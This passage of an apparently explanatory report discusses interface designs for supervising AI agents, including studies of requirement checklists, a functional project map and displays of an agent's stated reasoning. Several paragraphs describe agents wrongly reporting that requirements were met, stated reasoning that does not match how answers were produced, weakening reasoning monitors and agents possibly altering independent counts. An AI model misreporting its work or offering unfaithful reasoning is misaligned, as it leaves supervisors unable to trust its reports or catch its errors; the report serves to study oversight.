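| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With 48 judgements for each display, the difference in accuracy is only two answers. The gain in speed is also uncertain, because its confidence interval is consistent with no effect. The increase in misplaced confidence is more worrying, though its interval barely excludes zero.

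The requirements resemble constraints, but the researchers filled in the ticks by hand from the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display still showed a green tick. An ecological display would need to test each requirement against the website. The experiment shows the danger of attractive checks without independent data, but it does not show how well people would do with independent checks.

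*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) came closer to displaying the work domain. It gave developers a live map of a software project, arranged by what its parts do instead of by file. A developer could open a function to see its features, and the map highlighted whatever the coding agent had just changed. Eight developers used the map and a chat window, and eight used only the chat.

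Both groups completed all three tasks and scored similarly on understanding the project. The group with the map better understood how the project's parts were related, but reported higher mental demand and less trust in the agent. Lower trust helps only if it leads people to reject more bad work, and these results do not show that it did. Another language model drew the map from the code, so a mistake by that model could hide or misplace an important connection. The map also had no balances that would fail if the agent broke something.

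### Displaying the model's own reasoning

Many agent products instead display the agent's "thoughts, plans, and actions," which *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) identifies as a common design pattern. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users, all recruited for their experience, said they sometimes or often reviewed a model's stated reasoning. Other users may do so less.

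An agent's stated reasoning has two advantages over a display of the work domain. It is available when the agent does research or gives advice, where there may be no balance to check, and it can reveal a problem before the agent acts. If the agent writes that it will skip records in an outdated format, a supervisor can intervene before any go missing, whereas the record count shows the loss only afterwards.

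Better graphics can make records of agents' runs easier to use. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about past runs in an average of 90 seconds using a new interface and 145 seconds using an existing one. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared another graphic with ordinary text logs in a study of 20 people and concluded that the graphic helped them understand what an agent had done and find its errors.

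However, a clearer record may still be inaccurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. Participants in their study often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring stated reasoning had become less reliable in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

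A supervisor should therefore treat the agent's reasoning as a clue to what it may do or why something went wrong, and use independent measurements to establish what happened. If the agent writes in its reasoning that every record arrived but an independent count shows 40 missing, the supervisor should believe the count, provided the agent could not alter it.
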